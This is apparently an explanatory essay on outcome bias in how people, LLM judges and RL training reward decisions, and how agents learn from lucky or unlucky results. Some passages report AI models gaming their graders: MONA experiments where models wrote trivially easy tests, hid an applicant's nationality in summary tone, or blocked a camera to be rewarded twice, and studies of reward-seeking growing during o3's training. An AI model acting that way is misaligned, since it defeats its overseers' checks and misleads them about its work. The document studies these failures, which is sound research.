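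| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 97% | 2% | 1% |

The published measure is the share of verdicts that stayed the same, minus the share that a judge changes when it gets an identical prompt twice. It probably overstates the problem, because it counts a judge as missing the flaw even if the judge preferred the other answer from the start and was right to keep its verdict. The last column corrects for this by subtracting the second figure in each row from the first, assuming that such judges kept their verdict. By this rough estimate, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed about a quarter of the flaws. The current judges missed between 1% and 7%, and GPT-4o did about as well.

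The test also overstates the judges' ability because the errors are blatant. One rewritten solution calculates a pen's price from "the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale". A small slip in algebra would be much harder to spot. The judges may also have rejected the nonsense for its style, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that they followed the argument. When the clearer answer kept its reasoning but took on an emotional tone, the typical current judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%.

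### How much a correct answer should count

In both fallacy oversight and outcome bias, a good ending improves the rating of whatever led to it. But a physician who chose surgery at a known 8% risk made no mistake, whereas a wrong derivation is a fault even if it ends in the right number. A correct answer is also some evidence that the derivation is sound, while the reviewer learns nothing new about the physician's choice from the patient's survival.

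Suppose half of all derivations are sound, and that sound ones reach the right answer 95% of the time and flawed ones 20%. If a judge sees only that the answer is right, the chance that the derivation is sound is 83% (0.95/1.15). Suppose the judge also checks the steps, and flags an error in 80% of flawed derivations and 5% of sound ones. A flagged derivation then has a 6% chance of being sound if the final answer is unknown, and a 23% chance if the answer is known to be right.

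A judge is therefore right to give the answer some weight when it is unsure of its own checking, but if it is certain that a step is wrong, it should ignore the answer when rating the reasoning. Crediting the derivation because its answer is correct would be the same mistake as praising the physician because the patient lived.

### Lessons from a run that failed by chance

A mistaken judgement can do lasting damage if an agent saves it. Some agents write a short lesson after each run and read it before later runs. Nakayashiki tested whether lessons written after unlucky results lead agents to make bad decisions.

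The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices or making backups, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log showed how often each tool had worked in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, and one more result could never close the gap. In a scripted previous run, an agent picked one of the tools, which then either succeeded or failed with a temporary error.

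A model read this run and wrote a lesson from it. It followed instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents that has one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones. In a new session, the same model read the log, the previous result and the lesson, then named the tool it would use first. In other sessions, it read either a lesson from a run with the same tool but the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact instead of a lesson.

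Nakayashiki published the plan and the analysis code in advance, then ran the experiment on 11 models in one day and collected 90,084 answers. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool.

| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
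| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

After the better tool failed by chance, models with the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. Nakayashiki's main measure is the difference the result made to this rate with a lesson, minus the difference it made without one: (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

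Neither the news of the failure nor the lesson was enough by itself to cause the switch. Models shown the irrelevant fact had also been told about the failure, and they almost always kept the better tool. When the better tool had just succeeded, models given the lesson from a failure chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

The lesson also contained no new evidence about the tools. In one task, the better backup tool had worked in 309 of 365 runs and the other in 196. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.7% to 84.4%, which doesn't justify switching to the other tool, at 53.7%.

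Some of the 11.2-point effect may not be a mistake. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken.

A single lesson does little harm. If the agent normally uses the better backup tool, 15% of its runs fail. Suppose the lesson affects only the run after each failure and raises the chance of switching tools by 11.2 points. The agent's overall success rate then falls by about half a percentage point (0.153 × 0.112 × 0.31). These losses don't average out, however, because the models already chose the better tool nearly every time, so lucky runs could not improve their choices enough to offset the effect of unlucky ones.

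### Lucky successes had much less effect

When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no effect on average (0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5). Such lessons can still mislead a model, though. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks when given the lesson, and never when given the irrelevant fact. People are more easily swayed by a lucky success. In the card experiment, participants became more willing to rely on a student who had made the worse choice and won by luck.

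Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the asymmetry, but did not test this. For failed runs, the model is told to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something was wrong with the run. *Phantom guardrails*, another 2026 paper that Nakayashiki cites, found that AI systems for improving agents fixed failures that had never happened when, among other conditions, their instructions presupposed failures. After a lucky success, by contrast, the log still contains evidence that the tool is unreliable. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

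Some of the harm may come from misapplied advice rather than outcome bias. Nakayashiki quotes three lessons that misled a model, and all three recommend trying the other tool after an error within a run, which is often sensible. The mistake came when a new session applied the advice to the first choice of a new run. Nobody has measured how often each kind of mistake occurred.

### Two attempts to fix the lessons

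Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions. The first added a note to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second replaced ReasoningBank's two instructions with a single neutral one for both successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one had failed.

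| Model | Original instruction | With the note | Single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
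| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The first six models in the table showed a clear effect under the original instruction. The note reliably helped three of them, and the single instruction helped five. Neither reliably helped Mistral Large 4. Telling a grader to ignore the result only partly worked with people too, since Baron and Hershey's students still showed outcome bias after being told to rate the quality of the thinking.

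The single instruction did better on average, but it both used neutral wording and gave permission to change nothing, so either could explain its success. Nakayashiki also tested both remedies only on temporary failures, and a model that learns to ignore every failure would do badly when a tool has really broken.

Three models never chose the worse tool in these tests. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. But simple text checks would not reliably find harmful lessons. Two-thirds of Claude Opus 5.5's lessons from failures named the worse tool and did no harm. None of Grok 4.7's lessons from failures named it, yet Grok 4.7 still switched 10.5% of the time.

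Planting a bad instruction in an agent's memory is not a reliable test either. Nakayashiki also ordered the models to use the worse tool, without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never followed the order in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 followed it four times, but lessons they had written themselves misled both models.

Nakayashiki acknowledges several other limits. The models read one lesson once and named a tool without running it, so the experiment does not show what happens as lessons accumulate over months. Each model read only its own lessons, so a weak result could mean that the lesson was badly written or that the model read it badly. The study also did not test a memory that only restated the failure, so some of the effect could come from mentioning the failure twice. Language models did most of the work on the study, including the reviews, and no outside human reviewer has assessed it.

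### Learning from many noisy results

An agent can also learn from a long series of results without writing down any lessons. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B choose repeatedly between pairs of options, with a full record of earlier payoffs in the prompt. Like people and animals, the models tended to choose options that had done well relative to the alternative, even when those options had lower absolute payoffs.

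Suppose option A pays $5 and its alternative pays $3, while option B pays $8 and its alternative pays $10. A learner with this bias may later choose A over B, because A did better than its alternative and B did worse. More rounds would not correct this error, because it is a bias rather than noise. People made a similar error in the roulette experiment, where they rated a man's safe choice lower if the gamble he declined would have won.

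The models' bias disappeared when the prompt asked them to estimate the expected payoffs and grew when the prompt made the comparisons more explicit. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the same researchers found that explicit comparisons helped models choose from familiar sets of options but made them worse at choosing from new ones.

Models may also give too much weight to the latest result. In 2025, Horowitz and Plonsky found that models share some human biases but learn differently, and Nakayashiki cites their work as evidence that models react strongly to the most recent outcomes. In an extreme case, an agent choosing between two backup tools would keep the same tool after every success and switch after every failure. If the tools worked 84.7% and 53.7% of the time, the agent would use the better one in only about 75% of runs, however long it continued.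 It would succeed in 77% of runs, compared with 84.7% if it always used the better tool.

The models in Nakayashiki's experiment did much better than this when they had no misleading lesson. After a failure, those given an irrelevant fact stayed with the better tool 99.6% of the time. But they had a log of hundreds of earlier runs, which an agent new to a task does not have.

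## What an agent learns when it is rewarded by results

A grader who rewards luck misjudges individual decisions, but the greater harm may come later, when agents adapt to the rewards. An agent that earns more by making worse decisions has a reason to make them. This incentive can arise even when the grader sees every choice, knows all the odds and prefers the better option.

### A better option that usually looks worse

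Loewenfeld (2024), in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, gives the example of a politician deciding whether to build a dike. Floods are rare, so the dike will usually look like a waste of money. A voter who judges by results will usually re-elect a politician who built nothing, even if the voter would have wanted the dike beforehand. A politician who expects this may decide not to build the dike.

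Loewenfeld studied the problem with pairs of lotteries. An agent chooses option G or option B, the payoff goes to a principal, and she decides whether to give the agent a fixed bonus. In one pair, three states are equally likely:

| State | G pays | B pays | G minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,998 | 109 | +1,889 |
| 2 | 1,076 | 1,953 | −877 |
| 3 | 154 | 1,031 | −877 |
| Average | 1,076 | 1,031 | +45 |

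G's best, middle and worst payoffs are each 45 higher than B's, so anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer G, however they feel about risk. But B pays more in two of the three states.

In Loewenfeld's model, the principal gives weight λ to what happened and 1 − λ to how the options compared beforehand. If money is worth the same to her at every level, she rewards a choice of G in state *s* when

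λ(*G*ₛ − *B*ₛ) + (1 − λ)(average of *G* − average of *B*) > 0,

and rewards a choice of B when the left side is negative. A principal with λ = 0 has no outcome bias, and one with λ = 1 looks only at which option paid more this time.

In state 1, she rewards G whatever her λ. In states 2 and 3, the left side is −877λ + 45(1 − λ) = 45 − 922λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 45/922, or about 0.05. Above that level, choosing B earns the bonus in two of the three states, twice as often as choosing G. This takes only a small bias. In the model, a principal with λ = 0.05 evaluates the options as if the state that occurred had a probability of 37% instead of 33%. The threshold is higher when G has a bigger advantage. In another of Loewenfeld's pairs, G is better by 523 on average and the threshold is about 0.89.

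The problem arises because the bonus is all or nothing. If the principal paid in proportion to the left side of the formula, G would earn more on average for any λ, because the realised difference also averages +45, and luck would only add noise. With a fixed bonus, a win by 1,889 carries no more weight than a loss by 877. Elections, dismissals and pass/fail scores also don't reflect the size of the difference.

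An agent that learns by trial and error can end up choosing B without understanding any of this. The bonus is a much less noisy signal than the payoff, and it favours B, the worse option. With a fully biased principal, about 35 tries of each option would be enough to show that B earns more bonuses (at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power). Detecting from the payoffs that G is better would take about 4,400 tries of each, because the payoffs have a standard deviation of about 750.

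### Bonuses, beliefs and choices

Loewenfeld tested the model in a laboratory with a bonus of €10. A principal who withheld the bonus had to give it to another agent chosen at random, so she saved nothing. Some principals could base the bonus on both the choice and the result, and others only on the choice.

When B usually paid more than G, principals who knew the result rewarded B more often on average. Of the principals whose bonuses favoured one option, 71% favoured B but later chose G for themselves. The pattern disappeared when principals did not know the result. It also disappeared when Loewenfeld rearranged B's payoffs so that G paid more in two states out of three. The rearrangement left the odds of each payoff unchanged, so a preference for B's odds can't explain the bonuses.

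Loewenfeld estimates a λ of 0.59 for a representative principal, but few principals were close to that value. About 66% seem to have been fully biased, and most of the others unbiased. Principals who answered quickly or scored low on cognitive reflection (the habit of checking a tempting first answer) tended to be more biased. Stanovich and West found no link between bias and cognitive ability. The findings may differ because a reflection test also measures care.

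These two types alone can't explain the actual bonuses, which favoured B. An unbiased principal always rewards G and never B, while a fully biased one rewards B only twice as often as G. If 66% of principals were fully biased and the rest unbiased, G would earn the bonus 56% of the time (0.66/3 + 0.34) and B 44%, so an agent facing an unknown principal should still choose G. The bonuses probably favoured B because some principals fell between the two types. In the pair above, a principal with λ = 0.1 is nearly unbiased but already rewards B twice as often as G.

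Agents expected the bias, much as the agents in Brownback and Kuhn's game knew that showing a win would help them. When B usually paid more, most agents whose principals would know the result thought B was more likely to earn the bonus. If anything, they overestimated the bias, with an implied λ of 0.79. But most of the agents who expected B to earn more bonuses still chose G, and agents overall made similar choices whether or not principals knew the result.

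Kindness could explain this only if many agents cared more about the principal's earnings than about their own, which Loewenfeld finds unconvincing. A failure to think strategically seems to be at least part of the reason, since economics students and agents with high reflection scores were more likely to choose B when they expected it to earn the bonus. Outcome bias may therefore do the most harm when agents are sophisticated, as politicians and fund managers often are.

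The experiment is good evidence that outcome bias creates bad incentives, but weaker evidence that people act on them. Agents might learn to act on them with practice. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes a planned online follow-up in which some agents make 15 choices in each of four tasks for the same principal, and find out after each choice whether they earned the bonus. Principals also see a summary of the incentives they have created and can revise some of their decisions. If they reward B by mistake, many should correct it. The follow-up's registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (2025), lists the trial as completed, but its February 2026 update includes no results.

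### Disasters too rare to learn from

A precaution such as a dike can also lose out in automated training, where the grader has no outcome bias at all. Take a new version of the database move. If the agent skips the backup test, it loses the company's data in 1% of runs, for a score of −100, and otherwise succeeds, for a score of 1. If it runs the test, it never loses data but misses the deadline in 5% of runs, for a score of 0. The average scores are

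skipping: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01
testing: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

Testing is better. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and skips the test in four of them. The chance that none of those four ends in disaster is 0.99⁴, or 96%. When that happens, every run that skips the test scores a perfect 1, so the runs that include it can only tie or do worse.

| Result of the eight runs | Share of groups | Training moves the agent towards |
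|---|---|---|
| No disaster, no missed deadline | 78% | Neither |
| No disaster, at least one missed deadline | 18% | Skipping |
| At least one disaster | 4% | Testing |

With raw scores and a baseline, training would still get this right on average. A disaster scores 101 points lower than a success, while a missed deadline scores 1 point lower. Disasters are five times rarer, but their penalty is about a hundred times as large, so they have a larger effect on training.

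Standard GRPO removes that difference when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one run scores *d* points less than the other seven, which all score the same. The group's mean is then *d*/8 below the seven, so the bad run is 7*d*/8 below the mean. The standard deviation is

σ = √[((7*d*/8)² + 7 × (*d*/8)²) / 8] = √7 × *d*/8,

and the bad run's advantage is

−(7*d*/8) / (√7 × *d*/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

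The loss *d* cancels out, so a run that destroys the company's data gets −2.65, the same as a run that finishes late. Raising the penalty for a disaster from 100 points to a million would make almost no difference.

With the sizes equalised, what the agent learns depends on how often each outcome occurs, and missed deadlines are five times as common as disasters. Averaged over all possible groups, the four runs that skip the test gain a total of 0.28 from missed deadlines and lose 0.06 to disasters. Training therefore pushes the agent towards skipping the test, although skipping is much worse.

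Collecting more groups of eight would only reinforce this bias. Larger groups would help, because a disaster would more often fall in the same group as several missed deadlines and outweigh them. But if the agent skips the test half the time, a group would need more than 200 runs before the average update made testing more likely.

A trainer can avoid this bias by not dividing by σ, but evidence against skipping tests is still rare. It takes 299 skipped tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster, and until one occurs, the scores can only favour skipping. When a disaster occurs, it causes a very large update. Trainers often cap updates to keep training stable, and a tight cap would again make a disaster count for too little.

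### Near misses that count as successes

Many runs without a disaster still contain warnings. Suppose that without a test, the backup is unusable in 10% of runs, and that an error destroys the original data in 10% of runs, independently of the backup. The company loses its data only when both happen, which is in 1% of runs. In another 18%, exactly one happens, but the agent still completes the move, so it scores 1.

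Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define near misses as events that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations learn more easily from obvious failures than from near misses. They hypothesise that managers judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer. They distinguish this *perceived risk* from the calculated statistical risk, since someone can know that the risk is still 1% and yet worry less about it.

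In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data on past failures but left out a final paragraph about near misses for one group. Comparing the groups shows what the near-miss information adds to the failure data. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the 2012 paper's main result that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger of similar situations and take more risks. The result depends on that interpretation, because someone who sees the same event as a disaster that almost occurred has little reason to feel safer.

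It can be reasonable to feel slightly safer after a good result, unless it was a near miss. Suppose a grader thinks it equally likely that the agent's untested backups are unusable 10% of the time or 50% of the time. If the original is lost 10% of the time, the risk of losing the data is 1% or 5%. If the grader learns only that no data was lost, the probability of the higher backup failure rate falls from 50% to 49% (0.95/1.94). If the grader also learns that the backup was unusable and the original happened to survive, which the final score doesn't show, that probability rises to 83% (0.45/0.54).

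Near misses also let a grader estimate a rare risk from fewer runs. In 100 runs without a test, the grader should expect one disaster, give or take one, which is too few to estimate the true rate well. The grader should also expect about ten unusable backups and ten destroyed originals, each give or take three. Multiplying those two rates gives an estimate of the disaster risk with a typical error of about 42% of its true value, compared with about 100% for counting disasters. Counting disasters would take five or six times as many runs to be as precise.

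Multiplying the two fault rates works only if the faults are independent. If one failing disk can ruin both the original and the backup, the product will underestimate the risk, and more runs won't correct the error. The grader also has to check whether the backup worked in runs where nobody needed it. A pass/fail score doesn't show this, so every near miss counts as a success, and training reinforces the steps that led to it.

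### Habits that spread alongside success

Final scores can also reinforce habits that contributed nothing to a success. Suppose the database agent writes a long progress report in half of its runs, and succeeds 80% of the time with or without one. If four runs in a group of eight include a report, those four will succeed more often than the other four in 32% of such groups, less often in 32%, and equally often in 36%. So most groups make the useless habit either more common or less common, though these changes average out over many groups.

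A habit can spread more reliably if it shares a cause with something useful. Suppose a "thorough" style makes the agent test its backup and also copy customer records into its log. The agent works thoroughly in half of its runs and succeeds in 84% of those, compared with 76% of the rest. Training makes the thorough style more common, so the copying spreads too, although it doesn't improve the score. More runs would only strengthen the habit, because the score never penalises it.

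In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) borrows the term *cognitive pattern* for a computation inside an AI that influences its actions and can gain or lose influence through selection. In the forum note *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) applies the idea to motives. When a behaviour earns a high reward, training strengthens both the behaviour and the motive behind it, at the expense of other motives the model might have acted on. The motive may then carry over to similar tasks.

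If that is right, a trainer could try to change which motive training reinforces. *Inoculation prompting* attempts this by telling the model during training to exploit flaws in its tests, so that it learns to follow instructions instead of seeking reward. Puria warns that this might still reinforce reward-seeking and only tie it to certain situations, and that nobody can yet predict which will happen.

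Which habits spread also depends on how common they were at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls one such effect "rich-get-richer dynamics". In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number for each strategy, the average update to a strategy's number is

*p* × (*r* − *r̄*),

where *p* is how often the agent uses the strategy, *r* is the strategy's average score and *r̄* is the agent's overall average. Suppose an agent uses a careful method in 1% of runs, a sloppy shortcut in 29% and an unreliable method in 70%, with success rates of 90%, 80% and 30%. Its overall success rate is 45%. The update is then 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045 for the careful method and 0.29 × 0.35 = 0.10 for the shortcut. The shortcut gets more than 20 times as much reinforcement, although the careful method works better. As the shortcut takes over, the agent may rarely try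 the careful method at all.

The most systematic work on these effects is *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research and other AI research organisations. It introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers report verifying the framework in experiments on several training set-ups. A trainer could use such measurements to find out why an unwanted trait is spreading.

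The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that, whether or not it serves the task's purpose. A trick that works on one task is reinforced only when the agent practises that task, while reward-seeking can earn credit on all of them. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives the same prediction, and in it reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. This agreement is limited support, since both models may share the same simplifications.

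Experiments on real models have given mixed results. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader, which suggests that reward-seeking grew during the run. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training that rewards results, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that rewarding results doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

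## Grading the plan or its steps instead of the result

Training on results can teach an agent to skip its backup tests. A grader who reads the agent's plan can correct this on the first run, because anyone who knows databases can see that relying on an untested backup is a bad risk.

Ideally, the grader gives the score before anyone knows the result. In Brownback and Kuhn's game, this was enough to keep luck from affecting the punishments. In the database move, the grader would score step 4 before any copying begins, based on what the agent knew at that point. But the score then depends on the grader's own beliefs about what works, and more runs won't correct those beliefs if they're wrong.

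### Models that score steps

Nobody can read every step of millions of training runs, so researchers train a *process reward model*, which scores each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of process and outcome grading on grade-school maths problems. Annotators read a language model's solutions and marked the first step in each that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mark counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. Uesato and colleagues trained a process reward model on the resulting 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions, and a second scoring model only on whether final answers were right.

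A scoring model can pick the best of several finished solutions, or it can supply the reward during training. The table shows results for picking the best of 96 solutions to each problem.

| How the solver learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
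| From final answers | Scoring model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Scoring model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Scoring model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from final answers produced nearly as many right answers as learning from human solutions, but more of those answers relied on flawed reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. For example, the 11.4% would be 4.8% counting only flaws both annotators saw, and 18.0% counting flaws either saw.

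The scoring model trained on final answers did almost as well as the one trained on steps. Its predictions matched the step labels better than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from. Checking the steps is probably the easiest way to predict whether a maths answer will be right.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the improvement over training on final answers at about 8%.

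Step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model reads a solution, marks each step right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards only the prediction about the final answer. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a maths solution, and beat every other trained step-scoring model in the comparison.

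This method suits maths because a sound solution rarely ends in a wrong answer. If a power cut ruined a sound database migration, the same training would reward the model for predicting failure, and therefore for finding faults in good steps.

When a step-scoring model supplies the reward, a common choice is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

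*r*ₜ = log *q*(step *t* is correct | problem, steps 1 to *t*).

A step that is 97% likely to be correct adds −0.03 to the score and a step that is 50% likely adds −0.69, so one doubtful step lowers the score more than 20 sound ones. But because even sound steps lower the score, longer solutions score worse. If every step is 97% likely to be correct, a 20-step solution scores −0.61 and a 40-step solution scores −1.22. An agent could therefore raise its score by leaving out useful checks.

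The labelling scheme used by Uesato and colleagues would also need to change for agents. It marks everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, so an agent that noticed a bad backup and made a new one would get no credit for the repair.

### Rubrics for an agent's steps

A newer approach for agents replaces the step-scoring model with a fixed checklist. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small untrained model failed in 96.5% of its runs on long tasks. They also found that 85.6% of the groups of runs used for training contained no successes, and such groups provide no learning signal for GRPO. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed runs did something useful, such as carrying out a valid command or making progress on the task.

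TRCA gives credit for these actions. Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no tests for each type of task, five in each of three categories. *Evidence* tests check whether an action revealed something relevant, such as where an object is. *Execution* tests check whether it completed a required operation. *Invalidity* tests check whether it was malformed, rejected or pointlessly repeated. Ordinary code then applies the tests to every step, so training needs no further calls to a language model.

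One part of the step's reward counts every test it meets, with a penalty for invalid actions. The other part counts an evidence or execution test only the first time a run meets it:

step reward = 0.2 × (all tests met) + 0.8 × (tests met for the first time).

If each test is worth 0.2 points, finding the right cupboard earns 0.2 the first time and 0.04 for each repeat. Without this reduction for repeats, an agent could earn as much from repeating an easy step as from making progress. TRCA adds these rewards to the final result and compares steps taken in similar situations, as GiGPO does.

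The table shows success rates in the simulated household and web shop, averaged over three training runs.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO | TRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 1.5 billion parameters | 77.9% | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| Household, 7 billion | 83.3% | 90.8% | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Shop, 1.5 billion | 71.4% | 65.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Shop, 7 billion | 75.0% | 72.8% | 80.3% | 83.8% |

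TRCA clearly beats GRPO, but its lead over GraphGPO on household tasks could easily be chance. GraphHCA, which calculates step credit from results alone, did even better on those tasks with the smaller model, though that result comes from a different paper. The clearest benefit of the checklist is faster learning. On household tasks that involve two objects, Zhang and colleagues' method reached 69.2% success after 3,840 runs, while GRPO reached only 46.7% after 6,400.

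TRCA keeps luck in later steps from affecting a step's own reward, but it still judges each action by its immediate effect. An agent that sensibly opens the most likely cupboard may earn less if the object is elsewhere. The tests also cover only what the environment shows immediately, so an untested backup would look like a completed operation.

### Rewarding a forecast

A grader can instead score each step by predicting how useful it will be. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents on such predictions without passing later results back to earlier steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses the action *a* in state *s* that maximises

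reward now + expected future rewards.

Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), it maximises

reward now + the grader's approval of *a*,

where approval is the grader's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the grader expects to work.

The method was designed to stop agents from learning tricks that take several steps, but it also prevents later luck from affecting a step's score. A power cut at step 17 of the database move can't lower the reward for testing the backup at step 4.

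In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded it for writing correct tests but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

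Both methods used the same step rewards, so scoring the steps was not enough to prevent the trick. Ordinary training also credited the easy tests with the reward the code earned later.

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model did not use nationality, and scored about as well as possible without it.

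The third experiment had agents push a box into a hole on a simple grid, in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval scores, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do well, though with the right planning distance it still performed strongly without cheating.

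The protection works only if the approval doesn't depend on actual results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and the grader based its approval on the resulting decision. The trained model learned to use the tone of its summary to influence the copy, and nationality affected decisions again.

MONA limits performance. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no human grader would have approved it. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks were still fairly easy to detect. MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as writing code that simply lists the expected answers.

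The grader may also be wrong about ordinary steps. If it marks down backup tests as a waste of time, training will teach the agent to skip them, and the agent won't resume them however many databases it loses. The grader could learn from those losses, but the more its approval depends on how the agent's own runs turned out, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training.

### The case for grading results

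Results can reveal consequences that no grader foresaw, and they are easy to collect when a program can check them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a large model to solve maths, programming and logic problems, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the required format. The model's score on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek suspected that human ideas about good reasoning would have limited what the model could discover.

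DeepSeek also tried step-scoring models and found three problems. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, a step's correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, training against a step-scoring model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the agent finds ways to score well without doing what the trainer wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that if a model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the agent may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

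DeepSeek added that these failures don't show that step scoring can't work. Its step-scoring models ranked finished answers well, but during large-scale training their benefits did not justify the extra computation. When DeepSeek trained on answers alone, the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. A small reward for keeping to one language fixed this but slightly lowered performance.

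Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a theoretical argument for outcome grading. Suppose each step has a fixed reward and the grader sees only the total. If runs with steps A and B score 5, runs with only A score 3 and runs with only B score 2, the grader can work out that A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. More generally, a trainer can find the step rewards that best fit the recorded totals. The error in predicting a new policy's average return is then at most proportional to

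*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* log(*K*/δ) / *n*),

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of runs, *K* is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. *C* is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the recorded runs did. Under this bound, doubling the length of a plan multiplies the runs needed by at most eight if *C* stays the same. The cost of seeing only totals therefore grows much more slowly than many researchers had feared.

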